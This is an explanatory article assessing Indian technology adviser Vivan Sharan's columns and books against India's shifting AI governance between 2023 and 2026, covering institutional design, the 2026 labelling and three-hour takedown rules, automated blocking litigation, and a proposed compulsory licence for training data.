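# Vivan Sharan on India's AI governance and digital regulation

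## Vivan Sharan's work and the Indian policies at issue

Vivan Sharan is an Indian technology policy adviser and newspaper columnist. He is a partner at Koan Advisory Group, a consultancy in New Delhi, and has written since at least 2018 about how the Indian state regulates digital markets. His earlier columns are mainly about broadcasting, smartphones, data protection and trade. More recent ones discuss which public bodies should oversee artificial intelligence, who should answer for the content it generates, how developers should pay for copyrighted training data, and how tightly India should control data and computing. The government changed its position on AI several times over the same years, so the policy Sharan was arguing against depends on when a column was published.

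### Career and books

Sharan has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from St. Stephen's College in Delhi and a master's in economics from the University of Edinburgh, according to *Vivan Sharan*, a profile from the India School on Internet Governance. He sits on the board of the Esya Centre, a New Delhi think tank that works on innovation policy. He also advises SITARA, an accelerator for Indian science and technology, and co-founded Savikalpa Sciences, a healthcare research company.

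ZoomInfo's *Koan Advisory Group*, a business directory entry, lists the firm as having between 11 and 50 employees and annual revenue below $5 million. Koan combines legal, economic and investment expertise and works for some of the world's largest companies in India. Part of its work is investment advice. Much of the rest is advocacy, which involves using research to present clients' cases to officials and building coalitions of firms with the same aims. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Vivan Sharan*, he advises Fortune 500 companies, international organisations and governments, though neither biography names them. Businesses affected by the rules he writes about therefore pay his firm for advice, which is relevant context for his arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

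In his first book, *Wonked!: India in Search of an Economic Ideology* (Bloomsbury, 2019), Sharan argued that India needs a defined economic ideology that would strengthen its institutions and keep citizens' needs in view. Writing for a general reader, he worked through policy puzzles such as why a country with surplus power still has electricity shortages and how India could get more value from its agriculture. He called for a wider consensus among policymakers, companies and politicians about the path the country should take. According to the book's author note, he has also worked with the Observer Research Foundation, another Delhi think tank.

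Sharan wrote the second book, *The Dazzle of the Digital* (Routledge, 2022), with Meghna Bal, then a fellow at the Esya Centre. They warn against a blinkered idea of modernity that treats going digital as progress in itself, with examples ranging from public service delivery to private markets. Separate chapters cover "defaulting to e-governance", whether data is really the new oil, and the use of digital tools during the Covid pandemic. The concluding chapter is titled "Stepping Back to Leap Forward". The book is fairly sceptical for a technology consultant, which makes it hard to describe Sharan as wanting more technology everywhere and less government.

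### The columns

Sharan argues his positions on particular rules in the press. The inSIG profile lists the Hindustan Times and Mint among his outlets. He has also written for the Financial Express, FirstPost, The Pioneer, the media trade site Storyboard18, and ThePrint, a news site that runs a series on technology regulation with Koan. The blog weekendmacro reprints many of his columns from 2018 and 2019, usually with the original outlet, date and byline.

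Sharan's column about cricket gives a good idea of how he reasons. A 2007 law requires owners of sports rights to share live signals "of national importance" with Prasar Bharati, the public broadcaster. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that this duty covered only Prasar Bharati's own networks. In 2018 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting wanted to amend the law so that private cable and satellite networks would carry the shared signal too.

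In *Reinterpreting public interest broadcasting* (Mint, 2018), Sharan objected that this would ruin the incentive to buy the rights. Advertisers will pay less for a slot on a paid channel if a free channel is showing the same match. The rights holder would lose income, and Prasar Bharati would collect advertising money without taking any production risk. By his figures, broadcasting rights bring in well over 85% of revenue in Indian hockey and football. Prasar Bharati paid Rs 227 crore (2.27 billion rupees) for five years of Indian cricket rights in 1999, and a private broadcaster paid about twelve times as much for similar rights in 2006.

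Sharan concluded that the ministry was interpreting "public interest" to suit itself. The economics are plausible, but the column assumes without evidence that a household able to pay for cable can easily add a dish or an antenna to pick up the free channels. If many cannot, the ministry's case for wider access was better than he allowed.

He sometimes favours regulation. In an October 2018 FirstPost column, he discussed the cheap Chinese smartphones that then made up nearly 60% of the Indian market. He argued that the makers kept prices low by loading phones with other companies' apps, installing old operating systems that received few security updates, and including consent for all of this in the agreement buyers accept when they first switch on the phone. App companies that collected users' data were in effect subsidising the handsets. Sharan thought an outright ban on bundling was politically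 unlikely because it would raise prices. He asked instead for quality standards, pointing to an international security template called Common Criteria, and for government and industry to build the testing laboratories needed to enforce them. Buyers could not see the harm and sellers had no reason to fix it, so he wanted the state to step in.

Sharan also wrote regularly about trade policy. Sharan (2019), in *India should now get its trade negotiation act together*, criticised how India had handled its exit from talks on a large Asian trade pact. A month earlier, in a Financial Express column, he had asked why India's big dairy cooperatives so strongly opposed the same pact. He wrote that cooperatives and private dairies each handled about half of the organised market, and that private dairies stood to gain from exports. But only the cooperatives had real influence with the government, he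 argued, partly because politicians controlled most of the top appointments at the milk unions. He also challenged the cooperatives' claim to speak for farmers, citing a government plan that put the average producer's income at Rs 516 a month. In this column, as in the one on cricket, he asked who gains from a rule and who helped write it. Readers can fairly ask the same about a consultant's columns, though the answer would not show whether his argument about dairy was correct.

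By the mid-2020s, Sharan was writing more about online content. In *The unintended consequences of regulating User-Generated Content*, published in Storyboard18, Sharan (2024) responded to talks at the broadcasting ministry about bringing users' own posts and videos under a new broadcasting law. The site lists other pieces by him, including a technology policy outlook for the 2024 general election.

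The broadest recent statement of his views is *2025 and India's tech ambitions. What we got right and wrong*, a column he wrote for ThePrint as 2026 began. In it he called India's approach to AI regulation "scattered and internally inconsistent" and attacked the 2025 ban on real-money online games. He accepted that concerns about addiction, fraud and money laundering "are not trivial", but argued that income from these games had supported a wider community of creators and developers, which would now recover slowly, if at all. His argument depends on how much of that community's support came from real-money games, but he gave no figures for this.

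### Which Koan articles are Sharan's

Several people at Koan write for the firm's series with ThePrint. ThePrint's index of the series gives titles and summaries without bylines, so a reader has to check the foot of each article for the author. The review of 2025 ends with Sharan's name alone, and an article on labels for AI content ends with the name of Joshi, a manager at Koan. *India's AI rules risk curbing lawful content. Three-hour takedown policy is unprecedented* ends with only the note that "the authors work at Koan Advisory Group".

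The difference affects what one can say about his views. The unsigned article on the takedown rules welcomed the government's decision to relax its labelling requirements but objected to much else. Sharan had earlier called a proposal to watermark all AI-generated content on social media impractical. Nothing he signed shows that he objected to the draft and then came round to part of the final text. Older material published under the firm's name can't be assumed to reflect his views either. For example, a blog under that name, Koan Advisory Group (2019), carries an article on military policy towards Pakistan by one of the firm's legal associates.

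A Koan article counts as Sharan's only if his name is on it. If he co-wrote a piece, its argument belongs to both writers. His co-written work includes the 2022 book and columns with Sidharth Deb on data protection (2018), Megha Patnaik on music licensing (2019) and Ajai Garg on AI governance (2025). ThePrint's articles carry the line "views are personal", so they are no stronger evidence of Koan's official position than of Sharan's own.

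### Indian AI policy from 2023 to 2026

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. Sharan's criticism over cricket was directed at a different ministry, Information and Broadcasting. MeitY works largely from the Information Technology Act, 2000. In 2023 the government outlined a replacement, the Digital India Act, but three years later officials were still relying on the 2000 Act and the rules under it.

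In April 2023 the government said that it would not regulate AI, to leave room for innovation. In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay described how the government shifted within months towards regulating AI with a "risk-based, no-harm" approach.

On 1 March 2024 MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later it replaced the advisory with one that dropped that requirement. In the same month the government launched the IndiaAI Mission, a Rs 10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) programme to fund computing power, datasets, models and skills, as ThePrint's *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats* reports. The mission sits under MeitY, according to the Essex Artificial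 Intelligence Policy Observatory, so the same ministry promotes the industry and drafts most of the rules for it.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They found that since 2022 the government had alternated between a hands-off and a more interventionist approach, which had caused some confusion. Sharan's complaint about inconsistency therefore has support from outside the consultancy business.

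In January 2025 a draft report on AI governance was open for public comment. *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* (Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, 2025) was one of the responses sent to MeitY. *India Needs a Specialized Cadre for Truly Effective AI Governance* (Garg and Sharan, 2025) criticised the draft's reliance on a central committee. The final guidelines followed in November 2025 and did not propose a separate AI law. *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (Malhotra, 2025) summarised them as plans to build infrastructure, train people, close gaps in regulation and enforce accountability.

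MeitY then notified binding rules on content on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment*. Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* that platforms must now label AI-generated content and remove content within three hours of an order from the authorities, down from 36 hours. In his 2025 review, published before these rules, Sharan criticised the proposals.

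During the rest of 2026 the government moved towards the AI law that it had ruled out in 2023:

- In April, Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that a new official body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots.
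- In early July the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", as quoted in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He gave no date for a bill.
- On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It would concentrate on safety and form the basis for future rules, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He also said that law alone could not regulate AI and that industry had to take primary responsibility for the risks.
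- By 6 December the paper was late. MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption, as reported in Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

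## Who should govern AI and by what kind of rule

Sharan made his most direct argument about who should govern AI in a January 2025 Mint column written with Ajai Garg. They wanted experts in particular sectors to work across government institutions. The headline's word for these experts is "cadre", the usual Indian term for a body of officials in one service.

They were responding to the draft report on AI governance that MeitY had published about a week earlier. They called it "pro-innovation" and praised its drafters for considering the roles of developers, deployers and end-users, for seeking expertise in law and economics, and for not being too prescriptive. They also wrote that its discussion of watermarks for AI-generated content was in line with global trends. A year later Sharan called compulsory watermarking on social media impractical, which is consistent with having welcomed a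 discussion of watermarks.

### Specialists or a central committee

The draft came from a subcommittee under Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The subcommittee was part of an advisory group the government formed in November 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser, according to USISPF (2025), a US-India business forum. It proposed a permanent committee to coordinate the ministries and other public bodies that deal with AI, as Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* describes. Officials and outside experts would sit on the committee. A technical secretariat inside MeitY would advise it, according to a summary by Creative First, a film industry website.

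Garg and Sharan thought this familiar structure would fail in two areas. One was sectoral regulation, where existing regulators in fields such as banking, telecoms or health govern AI. The other was public procurement. A state hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, has to judge the seller's accuracy claims before it signs the contract. A national policy committee can't do this for every hospital, so someone at the hospital or in the state health department has to know what to ask.

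Ravindran's subcommittee had anticipated part of this objection. It accepted that specialised regulators needed to deal with AI in their own fields, but thought the result so far was fragmented. The disagreement is therefore about whether the government's bigger shortage is of coordination or expertise. The government could try to supply both, since a central committee doesn't stop regulators from hiring engineers. Garg and Sharan's case is stronger if few engineers are available, because a secretariat in MeitY would compete with the regulators for them.

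Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, describes a similar plan for an "AI Administrative Cadre" to help local governments that lack skilled staff. The government would offer senior Indian IT professionals who face difficulties in the global market incentives to join. A procurement guidebook would help officials who are nervous about buying AI. Hiring from industry would bring in knowledge quickly, but any cadre would need rules on conflicts of interest, because some recruits would be buying from, or regulating, companies they had recently worked for.

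### What the government set up

MeitY accepted comments on the draft until 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, and received more than 2,500. In July it appointed a new drafting committee, again chaired by Ravindran, which produced the November guidelines. In *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) agreed with much of Garg and Sharan's criticism. They wrote that officials and regulators "often do not have the technical grounding" to evaluate AI purchases, manage risks or oversee responsible use.

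They also gave sectoral regulators the leading role in enforcement. India would generally regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, would handle finance together with the finance ministry, and other regulators would handle their own fields. The government repeated in December that these regulators would remain responsible for enforcement (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

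The committee only partly addressed staffing, recommending training programmes for existing officials, including on procurement, but no specialist cadre. It also kept the central body that Garg and Sharan had opposed, now called the AI Governance Group. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair the group, a committee of experts would advise it, and the AI Safety Institute would test systems and have its own secretariat. But the suggested members included the central bank and the regulators for telecoms, securities and competition, so the group would at least include people who know those sectors.

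MeitY changed this in April 2026 when it announced the actual body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, and the other members include the scientific and economic advisers, senior civil servants and a national security representative. Nadkarni pointed out in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the sectoral regulators are missing. MeitY's top civil servant chairs the expert committee, which includes three industry associations and several academics, among them Ravindran.

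The group's powers make this omission more serious. The group will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Officials told Aryan that it would also direct most AI funding towards a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. It could put a use of AI in banking in the "deploy" category with no central banker taking part in the decision. Garg and Sharan's warning about centralisation applies much more to this group than to the one in the November guidelines.

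However, the regulators have kept their own powers. In mid-2026 the Reserve Bank proposed rules on how financial firms should manage the risks of AI and machine-learning models, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). The bank had also acted before MeitY. Ravindran and his colleagues adapted their seven guiding principles from a report by a Reserve Bank committee. This is good evidence for sectoral regulation, although finance is an easy case. Many uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, have no comparable regulator.

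### The "digital arrest" scam

Some problems also fall between existing regulators. In his review of 2025 for ThePrint, Sharan gave the example of the "digital arrest" scam. A fraudster posing as police contacts the victim through a messaging app or a call from a disguised number and frightens them into sending money through a bank or payment app. The bank sees only a transfer, the telecom company sees a disguised call, and the platform sees a breach of its policies. The police arrive after the money has gone, often to another state or country.

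Sharan argued that more reporting requirements would not solve this. He asked for "a new institutional backbone to combat financial crime" that would span the government and look at all the digital interactions involved.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier column. Ravindran's subcommittee had justified its central committee on much the same grounds, that each body was dealing with its own part of the problem and someone needed to look at the whole. A cadre wouldn't stop the scam either, because even skilled analysts at a bank or its regulator can't connect a transfer to a phone call they know nothing about.

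The two positions are compatible if Sharan's institution would work on live cases. Specialists from banks and telecom companies could staff a fraud centre that matched suspicious calls to payments within minutes, which would be very different from a committee that coordinated policy. But Sharan doesn't say who would run the institution, what data it could demand or whether it could freeze a payment. He calls it "whole-of-government", but the phrase doesn't clarify this much, because Ravindran's subcommittee used it to support a central committee, while Garg and Sharan wrote that such a committee fell short of a whole-of-government approach.

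A fraud centre's authority would also be a problem. Policy Circle's *AI command centre can plug cyber governance gaps*, which discusses a reported plan for an AI command centre, argues that such a body needs technical depth, clear protocols and authority across other regulators. The same is probably true of a fraud centre. A centre that couldn't give orders to banks and telecom companies would mostly receive reports, which is the kind of compliance work Sharan thinks has failed. But giving it that authority would create a powerful central agency with access to people's calls, messages and payments, and the column contains nothing about how to limit its power.

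His argument about the gaps themselves is stronger. In mid-2026 MeitY sent notices to WhatsApp about a new username feature, partly because it feared the feature would help digital arrest scams (Nadkarni 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). The notices dealt with only the messaging part of the fraud.

Much of what Sharan wants on AI is "light-touch" in the usual sense that it demands little of companies, but the term misdescribes the role he gives the state. He wants more expert officials and a new body to fight financial crime, and in 2018 he wanted the government to help build laboratories to test smartphones. All of this would cost public money, and he has not estimated how much.

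### Broad laws, narrow laws and standards

Whoever governs AI also has to choose between binding laws and something looser. *India must weigh its interests in AI carefully*, a September 2024 article by Koan writers in ThePrint, compares the options. The article doesn't name its authors, so it can't count as Sharan's own view.

The occasion was the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles that the UN General Assembly had just adopted. It calls for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI and for equal representation of all countries. The Koan writers thought that such ideals were hard to realise and left the real work to national lawmakers. They advised India to weigh its own interests before it committed itself to a path, and they considered three:

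- **A horizontal law**, which is one statute for AI in every sector. Their example was the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. They blamed the EU for regulating first and asking questions later, and counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators there.
- **Narrow laws** on particular technologies or activities. China has rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and California was then debating a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. The writers feared excessive state control and rules that would outlast their usefulness. India's 2023 telecom law, they pointed out, replaced one from 1885.
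- **Soft law**, meaning standards, codes and guidelines that aren't legally binding. This was their preference, because experts usually write technical standards and can revise them quickly.

In their case against the EU, they overstate what the AI Act requires. They wrote that high-risk systems need "prior approval", but the providers of most such systems assess their own compliance. In discussing narrow laws, they also leave out the kind of regulation that Garg and Sharan favoured. A law on deepfakes applies to one technology wherever people use it, whereas the Reserve Bank's proposed rules apply to one industry that already has a supervisor, so one can reject the Chinese and Californian models and still want binding rules for banks.

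Events since then have partly supported the writers. California and the European Commission both found their first plans too demanding, but neither chose to rely on voluntary standards alone. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, then a year later signed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

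The article describes how India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre tried in 2022 to set standards for fairness in AI without, in the writers' view, involving companies and civil society enough. Critics called the work impractical and the centre shelved it. Involving companies more closely might produce standards they will use, but it would also give them more influence over how strict those standards are. Ravindran and his colleagues also relied heavily on voluntary measures. They admitted that these lack legal force, and expected regulators to make some of them compulsory as the industry matured.

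The Koan writers were stricter about the government's own use of AI. They wanted "stringent safeguards" where the state deploys it, such as in airports and public services, because citizens have so much less power than the state. They also wanted officials to test systems in controlled trials before using them on the public. Their model was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which dealt with the effect of tools such as facial recognition on civil rights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows how easily a government can drop limits it has placed on itself. In India, the November guidelines address the state's use of AI mainly through training, while Nadkarni reports that ministries have submitted about 762 suggestions for applying it.

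### The case for a comprehensive law

The most direct challenge to soft law comes from people who want Parliament to legislate now. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) argued in August that India should abandon its light-touch approach and learn from the EU's risk categories and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Their main concern is employment. Because India has a very large, young population and limited social protection, they want legislation to provide skills training and some form of income support. They also want to require regulators' approval before anyone deploys AI-led automation in healthcare and finance.

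Jain and Tiwari don't estimate how many jobs are at risk, and a government could pay unemployment benefits without an AI law. The disagreement over prior approval is sharper, because Ravindran and his colleagues advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were really necessary. But Jain and Tiwari agree that rules must reflect the risks of each sector, and their plan would need something like Garg and Sharan's cadre, with people who can judge a diagnostic tool or a lending model.

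A better argument for a general law is that sectoral regulation leaves too much out. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious sectoral regulator, and the November guidelines acknowledge that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies. They also describe the Information Technology Act of 2000 as unclear about the duties of AI developers and deployers. More specialists wouldn't fix either problem, because officials can't enforce a duty that no law creates. The Koan writers' point that laws become outdated is a reason to draft carefully, but also a reason to replace the 2000 Act. Vaishnaw used it that way in June 2026, when he told the Press Trust of India that "the world of AI is very different" from the one in which Parliament passed that law, as quoted in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

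By then Parliament was pressing the government to act. In March 2026 the committee on communications and information technology had called for a comprehensive AI law, according to the May edition of Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). On 9 July the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that MeitY would consult interested groups and start drafting. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now justified a law. Ten months earlier the government had told the upper house that it did not need a single law across sectors at that stage, and Vaishnaw didn't explain what had changed, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted.

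Little is known about what the law would contain. Aryan (2026) reports in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that, besides safety, the promised consultation paper was to cover skills, inclusion, limits on harm and a "human-first approach". The paper would also be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). In the November guidelines, that term means building legal requirements into the design of systems so that the technology enforces them.

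It is still unclear who would enforce the proposed law. Parliament could create a new AI regulator, give MeitY more power, or set common duties and leave existing regulators such as the Reserve Bank to enforce them. Garg and Sharan's objection to centralisation applies much more to the first two options than to the third. No known column by Sharan addresses the proposed law.

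## Liability for AI-generated content and payment for training data

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 protects intermediaries, such as social media platforms, from liability for what their users post. This protection, known as safe harbour, limits how far courts and prosecutors can pursue a platform when a user posts an unlawful video. The law can hold the user responsible, but the user may be anonymous or abroad, while the platform is easy to find and can afford to pay.

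A platform has safe harbour only if it has not selected or altered the user's material, observes "due diligence", and promptly removes unlawful material once it has actual knowledge of it. In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean a court order or a government notification, so platforms did not have to judge the legal merits of every complaint. If a platform loses safe harbour, a prosecutor or claimant can bring a case against it over the user's post, but still has to prove that case.

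Parliament wrote section 79, but MeitY defines due diligence in rules it can change without a new Act. Sharan objects to how much the ministry wants to add.

### Compulsory marking and prior restraint

In his review of 2025 for ThePrint, Sharan wrote that compulsory watermarks on all AI-generated content were impractical and could reverse protections that depend on "reasonable due diligence, not prior restraint or exhaustive attribution". Prior restraint means stopping speech before publication.

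Sharan gave no evidence that marking is impractical, but others have. ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026) quotes Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, as saying that people acting in bad faith won't label their own videos. Platforms would have to find those videos themselves, with detection tools that he called "far from reliable".

The charge of prior restraint is weaker, because a label tells viewers how a video was made and doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. The charge has more force if a platform must check every upload before publishing it, since this delays posts and a cautious platform may reject what it can't classify.

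Sharan had made a related argument in his June 2024 column on the broadcasting ministry's draft bill. The bill would have applied television's advertising and programme codes to people who "systematically" produce news and current affairs online. Under one of those codes, content should not "offend good taste or decency", a rule that Sharan pointed out goes well beyond the limits on speech in the Constitution.

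Most of that column was about economics. India had about three million content creators, of whom 150,000 could earn money from their work, and the low cost of making and watching videos had allowed the market to grow. The ministry could not enforce its codes on creators abroad, so Indian creators would be at a disadvantage. He thought global apps with vast libraries would survive the extra scrutiny, but small services focused on India might not.

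In both columns Sharan objects to treating a platform like a broadcaster. A television channel chooses its programmes and can check each one before broadcast, whereas a platform receives uploads from millions of strangers. But his economic argument of 2024 applies less well to labels, because a comedian can still show an AI-made sketch after labelling it, whereas having to avoid bad taste may cause a comedian to lose the whole act.

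The proposal Sharan opposed in 2024 has returned in another form. According to the press freedom group CPJ, a new draft amendment would reclassify individual creators and independent journalists on Facebook or YouTube as publishers overseen by the broadcasting ministry. Courts have obstructed earlier attempts of this kind. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) recounts that courts suspended parts of a code of ethics for digital news media and that the Supreme Court halted a government fact-checking unit in March 2024.

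### One video under the February 2026 rules

MeitY released draft rules on synthetically generated information (SGI) in October 2025 and notified the final version on 10 February 2026, according to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). Suppose a user in Delhi asks an AI tool for a realistic video of a state minister taking a bribe, then uploads it to Instagram.

The video counts as SGI because it is artificial and appears real. The definition excludes good-faith editing and accessibility uses, according to Policy Circle, so a holiday clip with corrected colours would not count. If the AI tool is itself an intermediary, its operator must label the video and embed permanent metadata identifying its origin, according to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a law university's blog.

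Instagram must ask the user at upload whether the video is SGI. Because it has more than 50 lakh (5 million) users, it must also check the answer with automated tools before publishing. If the user says the video is SGI, or the tools detect it, Instagram adds a prominent label. If the user lies and the tools miss it, the video appears without a label and the government can hold the platform responsible.

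An unlawful video remains unlawful even if it is labelled. Platforms must also use automated tools to keep out unlawful synthetic content. Authorised officials, including police officers, can order the removal of anything they consider illegal under any Indian statute, and many of these orders go through Sahyog, an online government portal. Instagram would have three hours to comply with such an order, down from 36. For intimate images shared without consent, the deadline fell from 24 hours to two, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown*. If Instagram misses the deadline, it risks losing safe harbour and having to defend itself in court over the video.

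The minister could also complain directly to Instagram, which would then have seven days to resolve the grievance, down from 15. In some cases, it would also have to disclose the user's identity to the minister. After removing the video on an official order, Instagram would have to use automated tools to block exact copies. Previously, the rules asked large platforms only to "endeavour" to use such tools (Sinha, 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*).

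The October draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the screen. The final rules require only that people can easily notice the labels, and they define SGI more narrowly. These changes address part of Sharan's complaint about marking all AI content, but platforms must still detect artificial videos, which is the hardest part technically. MeitY also added a much stricter requirement, the three-hour deadline, which was not in the draft and on which it had not consulted.

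### The Koan article and its German figures

Sharan is not known to have published a signed comment on the final rules. The unsigned Koan article about them in ThePrint praises the flexible labels and a new duty to remind users regularly of the legal consequences of misusing synthetic content. It opens with the example of a clip of human-like cats in a soap opera, which it says users would have to declare. That is doubtful under the final definition, since few viewers would think the cats were real.

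Their criticism of the deadline is better. India's deadline applies to every kind of illegal content, whether or not AI made it, and they could find no other blanket deadline like it. The European Union requires platforms to remove content within an hour of an order, but only if it is terrorist content. They also object that MeitY skipped public consultation on the change, contrary to the government's 2014 policy. Because the executive wrote these rules without a parliamentary debate, consultation was the main chance for outsiders to point out problems.

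The writers predict that platforms will remove lawful posts to protect themselves, and they cite Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) as a warning. The law threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal content. According to the article, 99.7% of the comments deleted on Facebook and 98.9% of those deleted on YouTube "in compliance with this law" were lawful.

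The figures come from *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, a 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The researchers followed ten Facebook pages and ten YouTube channels in Germany, all belonging to large media outlets or politicians, from 30 June to 14 July 2023. They collected the comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones disappeared. Legal experts then read random samples of the missing comments and judged whether each was illegal.

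The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the user who wrote a comment had deleted it, and a user might have done so because of a spelling mistake. They wrote only that the high German figures "could reflect" NetzDG, so the study does not support the Koan article's phrase "in compliance with this law". The lawful comments also included spam, which most people would be happy for a platform to delete.

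The comparison with other countries doesn't clearly support the Koan writers either. In Sweden, where NetzDG did not apply, 94.6% of the deleted comments on both platforms were lawful. On YouTube, 11.46% of all German comments disappeared, compared with 7.23% in France and 4.07% in Sweden, as one would expect if the law had made platforms more cautious. But on Facebook the German rate was 0.58%, about half the French rate. Both platforms were subject to NetzDG, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

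The argument about incentives is still reasonable, because a platform usually loses very little by wrongly deleting a post but may face a court case for wrongly keeping one. However, the German study doesn't measure how much lawful speech platforms remove for that reason.

### The government's case for speed

MeitY's defence is that the harm happens quickly. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the ministry and head of the IndiaAI Mission, cited the sexualised images that users had made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot. If a platform removes such an image after 36 hours, he told ThePrint, "the damage is done". In January 2026 the government had sent X a formal notice about this material, which included images of women and minors. X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

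Singh also thought the deadline was easy to meet, because platforms already remove copyrighted cricket clips within minutes without waiting for a complaint. The comparison works for known material, which a computer can match against a copy supplied by the rights holder, but matching can't determine whether a new video of a minister is defamation or satire.

An unnamed industry expert gave ThePrint a stronger reason: a government order identifies the post. The expert said platforms already meet similar deadlines during elections by clicking the link and removing the content. The Broadband India Forum, whose patron members include Meta and Google, replied that companies need time for internal checks and approvals. Both may be right, since three hours is probably long enough to delete a post but not always long enough to find out whether the order is lawful.

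The argument from speed has two other limits. The three hours begin when the platform receives the order, not when the user uploads the video, so a deepfake can still stay online for days if an official is slow to issue the order. The argument is also strongest for intimate images and impersonation, but the deadline covers political criticism that an official considers unlawful too. Some in the industry have suggested a "stop-the-clock" system, which would deal with more of these cases. The platform would temporarily hide the post while it reviewed the order and the authorities responded, which would limit the spread without making the first decision final.

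### Automatic blocking reaches the courts

The largest visible effect so far has come from the duty to block copies. Sinha reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than a rise in government orders. The total doesn't show how many lawful posts Meta restricted, because a single banned video can have thousands of copies.

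On 25 November, Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the blocking mandate. He says in his petition that Meta hid birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes whose only common feature was the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader. If that is accurate, the system is blocking much more than identical copies. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January.

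The legal news site LiveLaw has brought its own case to make Meta restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings and to challenge the rule on automated blocking. The High Court issued notice, asking the other side to respond, on 19 November, according to LiveLaw (2026). In Bombay, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging the Sahyog portal and an amendment on content blocking. Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond* that Kamra had complained that the government had still not filed a reply.

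The government's weakest point may be procedure. When the Supreme Court upheld a separate blocking power in 2015, it relied on safeguards such as written reasons and a chance for the affected user to be heard. Orders now sent through Sahyog lack equivalent safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), a High Court held in October that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, although the rules do not require it.

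Sharan applied the phrase "prior restraint" to watermarks, but it better describes automatic blocking. Once an official objects to one person's post of a video, software can block another person's post without any court or official considering it, even if that post reports on the video or criticises it.

### A compulsory licence for training data

Sharan's other complaint in the 2025 review was about copyright. Developers train AI models on large quantities of text, music and images, much of it copyrighted. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) formed a committee to identify the copyright issues AI raises, assess whether existing law was adequate and recommend any changes. DPIIT's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) presents its proposal on training data under the slogan "One Nation One License One Payment".

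The committee wants a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, without asking the owner. A developer could not bypass a newspaper's paywall, for example, but could train on the articles once it had paid for access. Owners could not refuse this use of their work, but they would have a right to payment.

Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their AI systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. They would owe royalties only after a commercial launch, according to the Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model*. A new non-profit made up of rights holders' organisations would collect the money and distribute it through one member organisation for each type of work. Creators outside these organisations could also claim a share if they registered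 their works. Anyone affected could challenge the rates in court.

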